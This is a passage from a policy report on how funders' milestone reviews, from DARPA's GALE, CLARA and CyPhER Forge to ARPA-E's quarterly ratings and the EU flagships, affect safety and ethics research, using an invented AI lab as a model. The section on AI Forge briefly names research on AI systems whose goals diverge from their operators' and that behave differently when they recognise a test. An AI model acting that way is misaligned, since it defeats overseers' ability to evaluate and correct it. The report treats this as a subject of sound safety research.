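DARPA seems to have learned from the dispute. When it returned to speech recognition in 1984, its managers agreed evaluation methods with the researchers beforehand, and annual tests on shared material followed. Successful techniques spread quickly to every team and then into products. The National Research Council adds that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches, and that critics saw them as a sign of DARPA's retreat from basic research. Manso's theory of short reviews predicts roughly this pattern, with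 teams moving towards methods that already work.

### Demonstrations for the armed services

DARPA returned to speech research as part of Strategic Computing, a programme it announced in 1983 and expected to cost $1 billion over ten years. The programme had three showpiece applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a system to help the Navy manage air battles, and a self-driving land vehicle for the Army. DARPA chose them to interest the armed services in AI. According to a history by the Good Science Project, a group that studies how governments fund science, progress towards these applications often served to steer and benchmark the whole programme.

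Such applications required advances in basic science that nobody could schedule. The National Research Council contrasts the programme with Apollo, whose engineers mostly used established science. Contractors on the major projects struggled to meet their high-profile milestones because the AI did not work well enough or they could not fit it into a larger system. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI research were established defence companies, which were used to building equipment to a specification.

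The National Research Council does not record what work the vehicle's builders set aside to prepare for demonstrations, but its budget figures give a better idea of what happened to AI research as a whole. DARPA's spending on basic AI research rose from $21.6 million in 1984 to $36 million in 1988, while its spending on applied AI research rose from $56 million to $151 million. Basic research grew by two thirds, but its share of the total fell from 28% to 19%.

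These figures show that a field can lose share without losing money, so crowding out needs a careful definition. Basic researchers lost no money overall, and many gained, but a student choosing a career in 1988 would have found most of the new money in applied work. Similarly, a growing AI lab might add a few people to its safety team while tripling its capability team. The National Research Council warns that the split between basic and applied research is somewhat arbitrary. DARPA also budgeted Strategic Computing as an applied programme from the outset, so the shift in shares reflects what DARPA wanted to fund at least as much as any pressure from milestones.

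### Translation targets that rose every year

DARPA's Global Autonomous Language Exploitation programme (GALE) came closest to the kind of gate this report examines. It aimed to translate Arabic and Mandarin Chinese speech and text into English and extract the information military users needed. In 2005 DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, SRI International and BBN Technologies, for up to five years. Bergstein (2006) reported in *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* that DARPA would evaluate the teams every year and could eliminate the worst one or close the whole programme.

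The programme manager, Joseph Olive, set out the targets in a presentation. Olive (2006), in *Language Research at DARPA*, put existing systems at 55% accuracy for text and 35% for speech. After one year teams had to reach 75% and 65%, and after five years the goal was 95%. To score a translation, human editors changed it until it had the same meaning as a reference translation by a person. They then counted the changes:

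accuracy = 1 − (number of errors / number of words).

In Olive's example, a machine translated a report of a killing in the Iraqi city of Baquba but gave the place as "the city of penalty". Editors needed 11 changes in 33 words, for an accuracy of 67%. Scoring by editing was slower and more expensive than BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference. Olive thought BLEU was useful for research but a poor guide to whether a translation was accurate or even comprehensible, and that it favoured purely statistical systems. A team could not pass GALE just by learning to produce likely phrases.

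Even so, a simple count treats a wrong place name and a missing "the" as one error each, so a translation could be 95% accurate and still send a soldier to the wrong city. GALE's first targets measured average capability, which can hide the most serious errors.

In the first year's test, BBN's team scored 75.3% on Arabic text, 75.2% on Chinese text, 69.4% on Arabic speech and 67.1% on Mandarin speech. It cleared the text target by less than half a percentage point. One of its researchers described the work behind such scores as "trial and error guided by intuitions and some knowledge". The three teams took the test in June and waited three months to learn whether they had passed. Meanwhile, they all started on the second year's work in case they stayed in the program.

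DARPA's director and Olive judged that each team had made enough progress, so DARPA kept them all. The two then made the test harder. From the second year on, a team had to maintain high accuracy across a very large share of documents, so it could no longer make up for a bad translation with several good ones. Bergstein found that a BBN researcher already felt more pressure.

This change rewarded reliability as well as average performance by adding up the same scores differently, and it required no new safety budget. A funder could do something similar with an AI benchmark by measuring how often a model fails badly, although this would not detect failures that occur only outside tests.

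The Chinese results show how firmly DARPA enforced its targets. Language Log, a blog by linguists, reported that DARPA had set lower targets for Chinese than for Arabic, and that the Chinese systems still fell further short in two later rounds of tests. A panel at a meeting of GALE's lead researchers discussed how to respond. Around the same time, BBN received $13 million to continue its work on Arabic and then $5 million to reach its accuracy goals in Mandarin, according to Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*. The programme ran until 2011, and NIST, the US standards institute, organised its yearly translation tests.

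DARPA thus warned that it might eliminate teams but was more lenient in practice, at least with these teams in these years. The researchers could not have known this in advance, and the threat shaped their work. Neither Bergstein nor Olive describes a project that a team abandoned to reach its score. GALE is good evidence that annual targets concentrate effort on the measured task, but weak evidence about what they displace. The same limit applies to the speech programme and Strategic Computing. None of the three had a safety team that targets could have displaced, because hardly anyone was doing AI safety research in the modern sense.

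### CLARA: a proof for every answer

CLARA, short for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, opened for proposals in February 2026. It aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning. Machine learning systems, such as language models, handle many tasks but make errors that are hard to explain. Automated reasoning systems apply explicit logical rules and can prove their conclusions, but they work only in narrow areas. According to DARPA's *CLARA* page, the usual industry approach of attaching a reasoning tool to a machine learning system gives weak assurance. CLARA's teams are to build the reasoning into the learning system instead. The uses DARPA envisions range from logistics and weapons targeting to medicine and law.

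In both phases, the main metric requires a team's system to be fully verifiable and to have an error rate no higher than that of the best existing system. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) defines verifiability as automatically checking, by proof, that a system's outputs are correct. The programme also requires explanations that a person can follow, with no more than ten items at each level of detail. A separate metric requires the combined system to make correct decisions more reliably than a conventional one, including in unusual cases.

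On paper, a team has to satisfy both halves of CLARA's metric, accuracy and verification. Suppose the best existing system for a task makes 4 errors in 100 decisions. A new system that proves every answer but makes 5 errors fails, and so does one that makes 3 errors but leaves a tenth of its answers unproven. Once accuracy was good enough, a lab director could not help the lab by moving people from verification to accuracy.

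The pressure may instead affect which task a team chooses. Each team proposes its own application area, data and existing system for comparison. A team that finds full verification difficult therefore has a reason to choose a narrow task, or one where existing systems perform poorly. Harpy's small grammar made a hard target reachable in a similar way. DARPA has some protection against this, because independent validators check the comparisons and reviewers can reject an unambitious proposal.

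One applicant asked whether teams might tailor their systems to the scenarios that the validators set for the programme's two hackathons, where teams combine their tools to solve a shared problem. DARPA replied in the CLARA FAQs that hackathon performance is only part of one of six metrics, and that the validators will start writing scenarios after teams have chosen their own tasks. The top team at each hackathon wins a payment, but the two payments total at most $60,000 of a maximum $2 million award, so only about 3% of a team's money depends on beating the others.

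A proof also guarantees less than "fully verifiable" might suggest. Grosof gives the example of a targeting system with a rule against striking close to a school bus. The system can prove that it followed the rule, given what its sensors reported. If a neural network has mistaken the bus for a truck, the conclusion is wrong even though the proof is valid. Another applicant asked how likely a threat would have to be before such a system could include a bus in its target area. DARPA answered that CLARA focuses on producing probabilities, together with information about how trustworthy they are, such as upper and lower bounds. People still have to decide how much risk to accept.

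Most CLARA applicants also have little at stake. An award of $2 million over two years pays for a small team, and a university group that fails the review after the first phase will probably have other grants. If work began in June 2026 as planned, that review is due around September 2027.

### CyPhER Forge: fewer test flights and fewer missed alarms

CyPhER Forge applies AI to flight testing, which DARPA says can take up a quarter of an aircraft's development cost and more than half of its development time. Test pilots fly thousands of conditions, called test points, to check engineers' models of the aircraft. The programme's teams will build a digital twin, a computer model of the aircraft that learns during the flight, and an AI agent that uses the twin to choose the next manoeuvre. A good manoeuvre gives the twin as much information as possible without endangering the aircraft.

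DARPA first spends six months building shared test facilities. Teams then have 12 months to develop prototypes, and those with the best technical performance continue into a final phase of 18 months, which ends with flights of an experimental aircraft. This is a down-select. The agency sets a minimum and a more ambitious objective for most measures, and ranks teams on the rest:

| Measure | Phase 1 minimum (objective) | Phase 2 minimum (objective) |
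|---|---|---|
| Missed safety alarms | below 0.1 (0.05) | below 0.01 (0.005) |
| False safety alarms | below 0.2 (0.1) | below 0.1 (0.05) |
| Human interventions per manoeuvre | none set | below 0.1 (0.01) |
| Efficiency in exploring the aircraft's limits | none set | above 6 (10) |
| Information gained from manoeuvres | teams ranked | teams ranked |

A missed alarm is an unsafe manoeuvre that the system fails to flag, and a false alarm is a safe one that it flags. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 200 are unsafe. On the usual definition of these rates, it must miss fewer than 20 of the unsafe manoeuvres and wrongly flag fewer than 160 of the safe ones to meet the Phase 1 minimums. In Phase 2 the limits are 2 and 80. DARPA needs both measures because an agent could avoid all missed alarms by flagging every manoeuvre, but it would then never fly.

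Showing that a system meets the Phase 2 limit takes much more testing than Phase 1 does. If a system's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n unsafe manoeuvres is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1 if the system catches 29 unsafe manoeuvres in a row. For a rate below 0.01, it has to catch 299. Nobody would fly that many dangerous manoeuvres in a real aircraft, so most of the evidence has to come from simulations and records of past flights. The result depends on how accurate the simulation is, and it provides little information about dangers that the simulation leaves out.

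DARPA nevertheless names a different number as the primary metric for the programme's success: a tenfold cut in the test points needed to understand the aircraft to a given level of confidence. This target can conflict with safety because the most informative manoeuvres are often near the aircraft's limits, where its behaviour is hardest to predict, and a more cautious agent would avoid some of them.

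The CyPhER Forge solicitation requires teams to achieve the listed metrics, so an agent that misses 12% of unsafe manoeuvres in Phase 1 should fail however much it learns. If one team misses 9% and another misses 2%, both meet the minimum, and DARPA ranks teams on how much they learn. The first team could therefore rank higher by learning more from each flight. The second would gain from its lower miss rate only if DARPA gives credit for reaching the 5% objective, and the solicitation's main text gives no weights for that. Once a team meets the minimum, efficiency would probably take priority over safety where the two conflict.

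Two details suggest that efficiency may count for even more. In its description of Phase 1, DARPA says it will score the digital twins on their accuracy, speed, use of new data and estimates of uncertainty. That list omits the safety of the test agents, although the tables include safety limits. The agency's managers also have the discretion they showed in GALE. A manager whose programme's success depends on a tenfold saving might keep a team that narrowly missed the alarm limit but was far ahead on efficiency.

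However, better safety work can make testing faster. DARPA lists "coarse safety margins" among the causes of slow flight tests. Engineers who don't know exactly where the danger begins stay well away from it, whereas an agent that predicts danger accurately can go closer and learn more. Experts will also approve the agent's plans before each flight and supervise it in the air, and an unsafe manoeuvre could destroy the aircraft needed for the final demonstration. A team in Phase 2 therefore has strong reasons to care about safety apart from the metric.

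DARPA expected teams to start work between October and December 2026, so it has not yet chosen between them. Its first selection will show which measures it relies on when the best teams differ on safety and speed.

### AI Forge: safety topics as the purpose

CLARA and CyPhER Forge require assurance in systems built for other purposes. AI Forge, which DARPA set out in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes assurance itself the subject of the research. University teams will study how AI systems reach their decisions, how to keep them under human control, and how to make them resistant to deliberate attack. The programme offers these teams access to computing power and models on the scale that leading AI companies use.

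DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for researchers, explains why public money is needed. Military users want AI that works in life-or-death situations, protects private information, connects safely to old equipment and meets strict certification standards. Solving these problems brings no immediate commercial payoff, so private companies don't prioritise the work and it remains underfunded. DARPA hopes to reduce the risk of such research enough that companies will invest in it themselves.

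DARPA gives no spending figures to support this, and a funder benefits from describing a gap that it can fill. Eight leading AI companies also took part in the workshop that helped choose the research topics, which suggests that industry has some interest in them. Still, *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a similar point, that customers find safety hard to judge and may pay for other things. If DARPA's reasoning is right, public labs are among the few places where some of this research can happen, and a capability gate there would do more damage than the same gate at a company whose customers demanded safety.

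The guide sets no target accuracy score or failure rate. DARPA will judge the programme by its new techniques and by whether it creates lasting cooperation between government, universities and industry, with shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. Setting no numerical target removes the temptation to neglect safety for a capability score, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's proposal to give hard-to-measure tasks to separate workers without strong incentives. It also makes failure harder to recognise. DARPA plans to update the research topics every six months and wants the research to proceed through a series of fast-paced projects. If it renews projects based on quick results, teams may prefer to modestly improve an existing safety method rather than search for a new one.

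All three programmes define safety from a military operator's point of view. To an operator, a system is reliable if it carries out a specified task within set limits and under expected conditions, including attack. Alignment researchers also study whether a system has learned goals that would lead it to act differently once conditions change or supervision weakens. CLARA's proofs and CyPhER Forge's alarm rates do not test for that. AI Forge comes much closer, because its topics include systems whose goals diverge from their operators' intentions and systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. The ten safety researchers in the invented lab were studying the second of these problems when the benchmark deadline approached.

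## ARPA-E: quarterly ratings and early termination

DARPA seems to have enforced its targets in GALE less strictly than it threatened to, but one programme is thin evidence. ARPA-E, the energy agency that Congress modelled on DARPA, provides much more. Its staff rate every project every quarter, and the National Academies analysed the ratings from the agency's first six years. The ratings show how often a public funder with a legal duty to stop failing work actually stopped it, but they can't show what happens to AI safety research, because the projects were about batteries, solar panels and other energy technology.

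### A duty with room for judgement

ARPA-E's statute makes the agency's head responsible for judging programmes by technical milestones and ending those that are not achieving their goals, according to the text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—energy* as of April 2026. A programme is usually a group of projects on one theme, such as storing electricity for the grid. Each programme has its own director, whose duties include recommending when to end whole projects.

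The statute does not say how many missed milestones should end a project. However, according to the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*, a congressional report on the 2007 law that created the agency said its head was expected to act quickly when a project missed its milestones, by either changing the project or ending it.

ARPA-E and each new team expect to spend about 90 days negotiating the award. They start from the final result they hope for and work backwards to go/no-go milestones, the first usually falling early in the second year. Teams tend to propose targets they think they can reach, and the agency encourages them to go "to the edge, but not over". The targets must be specific and measurable. In a 2014 programme on solar arrays, for example, one set of goals was to capture more than 30% of the incoming solar energy at a cost below $125 per square metre, with a projected performance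 loss below 1% a year.

ARPA-E sets aside the money for the whole project at the start. So unlike teams at an ordinary Department of Energy gate, a team that keeps meeting its milestones doesn't depend on Congress for more money later.

### One quarterly review

Suppose a team must show by month 15 that its new battery survives 500 charges, and the battery fails after 350. The team sends ARPA-E a status report and meets the programme director to go through the data. The director and technical advisers try to work out what the team has learned and why the battery fell short.

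The director then rates the project's technical progress, cost, schedule and overall state. Green means the project is on track. Yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed major go/no-go milestones and may not recover. The 500 charges were a go/no-go milestone, so this project may well get a red rating.

ARPA-E can still let the project continue, or it can redirect the work, put it on hold until more data arrive, suspend it, or end it. If a bad batch of material caused the failure, the team might get three more months. If 500 charges now looks impossible, ARPA-E and the team might agree on 400, provided there is still "a clear path to the final objective". In difficult cases they may talk every week.

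### Most projects with a red rating survived

According to the National Academies, ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. The 440 figure is doubtful because the same chapter also says that the agency had started 471 projects by the end of 2015 and that only 234 were complete. The 440 may include projects that were still running and could yet fail. If all 25 terminations were among the 234, the rate was about 11%.

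Red ratings were much more common than terminations. Directors rated 55% of project quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red, but 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. Even if the termination rate was 11%, ARPA-E let nearly three-quarters of the projects with a red rating continue. Of the 25 projects it ended, 22 were rated red in their last quarter.

The overall rating often stayed the same from one quarter to the next:

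| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red project had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter. This figure is somewhat too high because it excludes projects that ARPA-E ended before their next rating. Some ratings may also have improved because the milestones became easier.

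Staff added or deleted a milestone in at least 45% of projects, and in 17% they did so at least once a year. The true figures are probably higher, since the agency's database could not flag changes to an existing milestone's target or date. Projects also gained an average of half a year and $0.2 million, compared with an average award of $2.3 million.

ARPA-E has no rule that ends a project after, say, two red quarters in a row. The National Academies saw advantages in this, because a lead researcher's illness could produce two bad quarters in an otherwise promising project. Leniency also suits the way the agency chooses projects. Almost half of them would not have been funded if it had picked the applications with the highest review scores. An agency that deliberately picks risky projects has to expect missed milestones, and Manso's theory suggests it should tolerate them.

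### What staff did with struggling projects

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. The National Academies had drawn on earlier work by the same two researchers, so the two studies are not independent. Goldstein and Kearney treat each project as a set of options to abandon it or to cut or extend its budget or timeline. Options are valuable because staff can wait for evidence before using them. For example, if an agency funds ten projects at $1 million a year each for three years, and four look hopeless after the first year, stopping those four saves $8 million.

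ARPA-E staff often revised projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. A team that is on track therefore gains little by doing better, unlike a team in a down-select, where teams compete to stay funded.

Projects that staff shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size. Staff may have correctly identified the weak projects, but the cuts could also have caused the shortfall, for instance by removing the months a team had planned for finishing its experiments and writing them up. If so, early cuts would do the most damage to research whose results come late, which includes much of alignment research.

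### Why a lenient gate can still create pressure

The incentive argument depends on the assumption that a lab's survival depends on passing its milestone reviews. ARPA-E's record weakens that assumption, because the agency changed projects more often than it ended them.

The invented lab with 100 staff shows how much leniency could matter. When survival was worth 62.5 to its director, the director put everyone on capability. Now suppose the funder spares a lab that misses its target with probability m. If p is the chance of reaching the target, the chance of survival becomes

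p + m(1 − p) = m + (1 − m)p.

Raising p is now worth (1 − m) times as much as before. If the funder forgives just one miss in five (m = 0.2), the director acts as if survival were worth 0.8 × 62.5 = 50, and keeps 36 people on safety instead of none. The lab then reaches its target 80% of the time and survives 84% of the time.

However, the director acts on the leniency they expect, which may differ from the funder's actual leniency. A director who wrongly believes that m is zero will move all 100 people to capability, so the lab is certain to pass and the funder has nothing to terminate. A funder that never enforced its targets would also have no terminations. The number of terminations is therefore weak evidence of how much pressure a threat creates. ARPA-E's 25 terminations could reflect a mild threat, or a strong one that made most teams work hard to avoid termination.

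Teams had some reason to take the threat seriously. By May 2015, the agency had ended 21 projects for missing milestones, according to the National Academies. A team also couldn't rely on one sympathetic official, since programme directors serve three-year terms and 70% of projects changed director at least once. Still, the National Academies' assessment found no link between a change of director and early termination.

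Frequent reviews also help teams learn how their progress is rated. Under ARPA-E's system, the director of the hypothetical lab with forty researchers would have had several ratings by month 14 and could ask for more time. An extra six months might let the lab keep its safety team. But a lab with quarterly ratings also has reason to worry about its score four times a year.

Renegotiation could also hurt safety research. If the final objective is a benchmark score and staff approve changes that keep it within reach, a safety milestone is the easiest one to delete. ARPA-E records the category of each milestone it changes, so researchers could test a similar idea by checking whether teams that fell behind on technical work were more likely to lose their milestones for bringing the technology to market.

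A national AI lab would also have more at stake. An ARPA-E team could lose one award, usually of a few million dollars, while the lab could be closed. But an agency with hundreds of projects can end 25 of them without admitting that its whole programme has failed. A government with a single lab might find closing it too embarrassing, and the lab's director might know that.

### A rating for market readiness

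In 2015 ARPA-E added a rating for technology-to-market performance, meaning a team's progress in preparing its technology for commercial use. The agency had set up a programme for this work around 2011, and the programme had 13 advisers at the time of the National Academies assessment. Before receiving any money, a team had to write a plan for reaching the market, and an adviser helped it set milestones for doing so.

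ARPA-E thus gave commercialization, which a technical demonstration can leave out, its own milestones, specialist staff and rating. A funder could do the same for safety research, but a separate rating might not carry much weight in the final decision. The National Academies' figures are for overall ratings, so they don't show whether a weak market rating ever endangered a project with good technical results.

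Such a requirement can also come too early. Few energy technologies can go from concept to market within a three-year project, and the National Academies warned that early-stage teams could face milestones for attracting investors before they knew whether their ideas worked. Young companies, especially those from university research, found the help with commercialization useful, while companies with commercial experience said it added little. The committee suggested making full market plans optional and asking other teams only to describe possible products. A safety review would need similar flexibility, because reviewers may learn little about the finished AI system from tests on an early prototype.

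Teams also have their own reason to prepare for the market, since they will need other funding when ARPA-E's support ends. Safety research often does not help attract such funding, so a safety rating would have to provide more of the incentive.

The statute requires ARPA-E to spend at least 5% of its annual appropriation on technology transfer and outreach, up from 2.5% before a 2011 amendment. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) puts the agency's 2025 budget at $460 million, so 5% would be $23 million. The minimum applies to the agency's whole budget, so the statute would allow one team to spend nothing on technology transfer if the agency spent enough elsewhere.

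Nobody seems to have measured whether the 5% rule made a difference. The 2017 committee considered the market programme too new for a full analysis and recommended further study. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that companies with ARPA-E awards later gained more patents and funding than unsuccessful applicants. That comparison measures the effect of the whole award, including the money for technical work, so although ARPA-E is a precedent for a ring-fenced budget, it doesn't show whether ring-fencing works.

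Non-technical conditions also need enforcement. In *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026), an audit published in June, the DOE Office of Inspector General called on ARPA-E to do more to fulfil its US manufacturing requirement.

### The review process in 2026

The main features of the system appear to have survived. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy still describes "strict technical and commercialization milestones" that allow ARPA-E to move money quickly to the most promising technologies. The termination rate may have changed, however. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* puts the number of projects since 2009 at more than 1,700, almost four times the number in the 2017 data.

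The National Academies published a second evaluation of the agency in August 2026. According to Lowry, it recommends that the agency use performance measures that reward risk-taking and that it better communicate lessons from projects that missed their milestones. Those lessons might show what teams gave up when they fell behind, which the ratings do not.

Two other changes this year affect different decisions. Patel (2026) reports in *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* that the agency is testing a quicker way to make funding decisions on exploratory research. In January, Congress barred the Department of Energy from ending awards for no longer serving programme goals or agency priorities, according to the EFI Foundation, an energy policy group. This rule restricts terminations that follow a change in the funder's mission, not those for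 missed milestones.

ARPA-E's own funding is less secure than that of its projects. The Department of Energy asked Congress to cut the agency's budget from $460 million to $200 million for 2026, and the statute allowed the second evaluation to recommend closing the agency. The 2017 committee warned, in a passage quoted by the innovation policy group SSTI, that pressure to show short-term successes could seriously harm the agency's chances of achieving its mission. An agency under that pressure might become stricter with its teams, so a lab can't be sure that a funder that has been lenient will still be lenient at the next review.

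## The EU flagships: ten-year projects under periodic review

The European Commission, the EU's executive, offered some researchers longer funding than ARPA-E does. In 2013 it launched two "flagships", large research projects it planned to support for up to ten years. The Human Brain Project set out to study and simulate the brain with powerful computers, and the Graphene Flagship develops uses for graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick. The Commission planned to add a third flagship, on quantum technologies, in 2018. The first two also funded research on the ethics or health effects of their work, so they show how such research fared over years of reviews.

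### A long promise, paid in short grants

The Commission wanted each of the first two flagships to attract about €1 billion. It planned to provide €500 million itself and expected universities, national funders and companies to add the rest, as Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues explain in *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation* (2017). The Commission had appointed them as an expert panel to evaluate the flagships.

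The Commission funded the flagships in stages. The Human Brain Project received €54 million for a ramp-up phase from October 2013 to March 2016. In 2015 the Commission signed a partnership agreement with each flagship for the duration of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. The agreement still required each flagship to propose a work plan for each new phase, which experts had to assess before the Commission signed a grant. Independent experts also reviewed progress during the grants. Each flagship received €89 million for April 2016 to March 2018, and the Commission planned €88 million each for the next two years. *HBP and Graphene Flagships State of Play*, by the Commission official Aymard de Touzalin (2017), gives €150 million for Graphene's third grant, from April 2020 to March 2023.

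The Commission invited only the existing flagship to apply at these gates, so they were not down-selects. Applying still took a lot of time. Graphene's representatives told the panel that two-year grants kept them bidding constantly, and that each bid had to balance the interests of more than 100 partners. The panel recommended longer grants, and Graphene's third grant ran for three years. At an AI lab, two-year grants would also put frequent pressure on safety staff.

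### The revolt against the Human Brain Project

In July 2014 neuroscientists attacked the Human Brain Project's science and management in an open letter to the European Commission and threatened a boycott. The letter quickly gathered more than 800 signatures, Scientific American reported. The project's three-person executive committee had decided to cut cognitive and systems neuroscience, which studies how circuits in the brain produce perception, thought and behaviour. Some critics also doubted that anyone could simulate a human brain within ten years, or feared that the project would take money from other brain research.

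That September the project's managers set up a mediation panel of 27 experts, and all but two sided with the critics on almost every point. In its March 2015 report, the panel criticised the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, notably Henry Markram, who had initiated the project, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the project's board had by then voted to disband the executive committee.

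*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's final evaluation, summarizes the mediators' scientific advice. The mediators wanted the project to set concrete goals it could reach in the time available and to concentrate on fewer activities. They also asked it to bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, build several complementary models of the brain, open part of its budget to outside researchers, and describe its aims accurately to the public.

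The Commission's own reviewers reached similar conclusions in early 2015. In *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, the journalist Bob Grant summed up their message as reform or die. The Commission used both sets of findings to negotiate a new plan with the project. The project revised its goals and separated scientific leadership from financial decisions and daily management, then received its €89 million. Like ARPA-E in most cases, the Commission changed a troubled project instead of ending it.

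The executive committee had dropped a whole field of research from its plans without missing any milestone. Comparing staffing before and after a review would not have revealed this. The field came back because hundreds of outside scientists protested and threatened to withhold their cooperation, support that a small safety team at an AI lab may not have.

### What the final evaluation counted as success

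The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after receiving €607 million from the EU. Pipa and colleagues judged it a success. They gave most weight to EBRAINS, a set of shared data, software and computing services for brain research, which had 8,475 users by the end of the project. They also praised a detailed three-dimensional brain atlas and personalised brain models that doctors were testing in epilepsy surgery. They counted more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 new companies.

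The Human Brain Project had 15 key performance indicators and exceeded its targets on nine, particularly those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed data to it. These indicators fitted the revised goals better than the original ambition. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* points out that, as critics had predicted, the project never simulated an entire human brain.

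The evaluation has no chapter on ethics. In the chapter on education and outreach, the evaluators credit the project with consulting the public on ethical, social and philosophical questions, and elsewhere they praise EBRAINS for complying with data protection law. All five evaluators had taken part in some or all of the earlier reviews, so the evaluation probably reflects what reviewers had valued throughout.

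### The ethics team's budget

Scientists planned an ethics programme for the Human Brain Project from their first preparatory meeting in 2010. The resulting team, Ethics and Society, studied possible future uses of the research, analysed philosophical problems such as how to recognise consciousness, consulted the public, and checked that the project followed ethical and legal rules. Each technical division also appointed a rapporteur to report ethical concerns.

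In the ramp-up phase, the team had €3 million, or 4.1% of the project's €72.5 million budget. Under the next grant, it had €4 million, or 4.5% of €89 million. That grant was also shorter, so the team's annual funding rose from €1.2 million to €2 million.

The ethics team's share rose slightly even though money was tight and managers could have cut it. Research Professional News reported that the mediators had warned of reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies reluctant to join. The project also had to make room for the neuroscience it had cut.

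The evidence for later years is less precise. EBRAINS puts the share at between 3% and 5% throughout, and explains that the Commission and the project's partners recognised the need for this work from the start. The share could have fallen by as much as a third after 2018 and stayed within that range. But the Danish Board of Technology's *Human Brain Project* confirms that the team continued into the final phase, under the new name Responsible Research and Innovation.

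A share this small may survive partly because protecting it barely lowers a lab's chance of passing review. In the invented AI lab with 100 staff, 4.5% would protect four or five people. Under the heaviest pressure, when the director would otherwise move everyone to capability work, keeping those four or five on safety would lower the chance of passing only from 100% to about 98%. A funder that wanted to protect more research, such as the 25% proposed for a European public AI lab, would be asking the lab to accept a much larger drop.

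### Compliance grew inside the protected budget

The team remained funded through the reviews, but its work changed. After the mediation and the first review, the Commission made clear that it wanted the team to ensure all the project's research met legal and ethical rules. The team expanded its small governance and regulation unit into an "ethics management" unit, which wrote standard procedures and recorded ethical approvals.

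In *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design*, Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2021) report from their experience inside the team that compliance tends to dominate because its urgency is easy to explain. When the EU's data protection law came into force, researchers across the project paid attention, and managers could justify moving resources to create a data protection officer post. Work on more speculative questions, such as what would follow if someone created artificial consciousness, had no deadline or legal penalty.

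The way the work was measured added to this difference. The team's own indicators included the number of papers it published, workshops it held and ethics approvals it reviewed. Stahl and colleagues doubt that such counts measure the quality or lasting effect of the work. A philosopher who persuades a laboratory to change direction may have much less to show a reviewer than a unit that processes approvals.

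Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift, but here it happened within the ethics budget instead of between ethics and neuroscience. Compliance did not take over completely, and the team deliberately kept it separate from its other work, partly because its researchers needed scientists to talk to them openly and feared that scientists would not confide in auditors. An AI lab with a ring-fenced safety budget could drift in the same way, from searching for hidden failures towards running standard tests and filing the results.

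### Graphene's health research

Graphene's managers took a narrower approach. They handled ethics alongside law, finance and administration, and asked a separate unit, Health and Environment, to find out whether graphene-based materials could harm people, animals or the environment. The unit was led by nanoscientists and was also supposed to help solve the problem if a material proved toxic. Carrozza and colleagues don't give the unit's budget, so its share of funding can't be compared with that of the brain project's ethics team.

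Evaluators predicted that the Graphene Flagship's papers and patents would have a significant effect on innovation when combined with European collaboration on standards, manufacturing methods, quality control, and health and safety. In their account, safety research helps companies bring graphene to market, and is neither an achievement in itself nor an overhead.

The Commission's reviewers were also interested in the market. The Graphene Flagship (2017) announced that they had commended it for becoming more industrial. It had reported more than 600 publications, 37 patent applications, 17 products and six new companies in a year. This is the flagship's own account of its review, and it may have chosen the most impressive figures. The number of companies taking part had grown from 16 in 2013 to 53 in 2016, and a company that plans to sell a new material has good reason to want toxicity data.

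So Graphene's safety research was under less threat than alignment research would be at a funding review that required benchmark results, because making a material safer to sell contributes to innovation, which is the result reviewers wanted. Safety research would be less protected if it found that nobody should sell the material, since the flagship would then lose a product.

Reviewers treated the brain project's ethics team similarly. Stahl and colleagues report that reviewers and the Commission valued the team's public consultations as a way to build a community of users around EBRAINS. In both flagships, reviewers credited this research when it helped deliver the main product, while research that might question the product depended more on a protected budget.

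### Indicators for the Quantum Flagship

The Commission planned to raise €1 billion of public and private money over ten years for the Quantum Flagship. The flagship would turn research on secure communication, sensing, simulation and computing into technology that industry could use. In an evaluation written before it started, Carrozza and colleagues recommended indicators that would let the Commission compare all the flagships.

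They thought the existing indicators relied too much on counting papers, doctoral students and contacts with companies. They wanted to measure how seriously industry was involved, how much a flagship invested in scientific equipment, its potential economic effect, and how well people from different disciplines worked together. None of their suggested indicators measured harm to people or society. The new flagship could have adopted other indicators, but this was the Commission's main expert advice on indicators while it prepared the launch.

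The panel proposed an indicator that could have worked against safety research. It was meant to show that a flagship was phasing out unpromising activities and moving the resources to research "more likely to lead to innovation". The panel was probably thinking of failed devices and materials, but a study of how criminals might misuse a quantum computer would also look unpromising by that standard, because it would not lead to a product. A director who had to show reviewers that something was being phased out might choose that study.

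### Protected, or kept out of the way?

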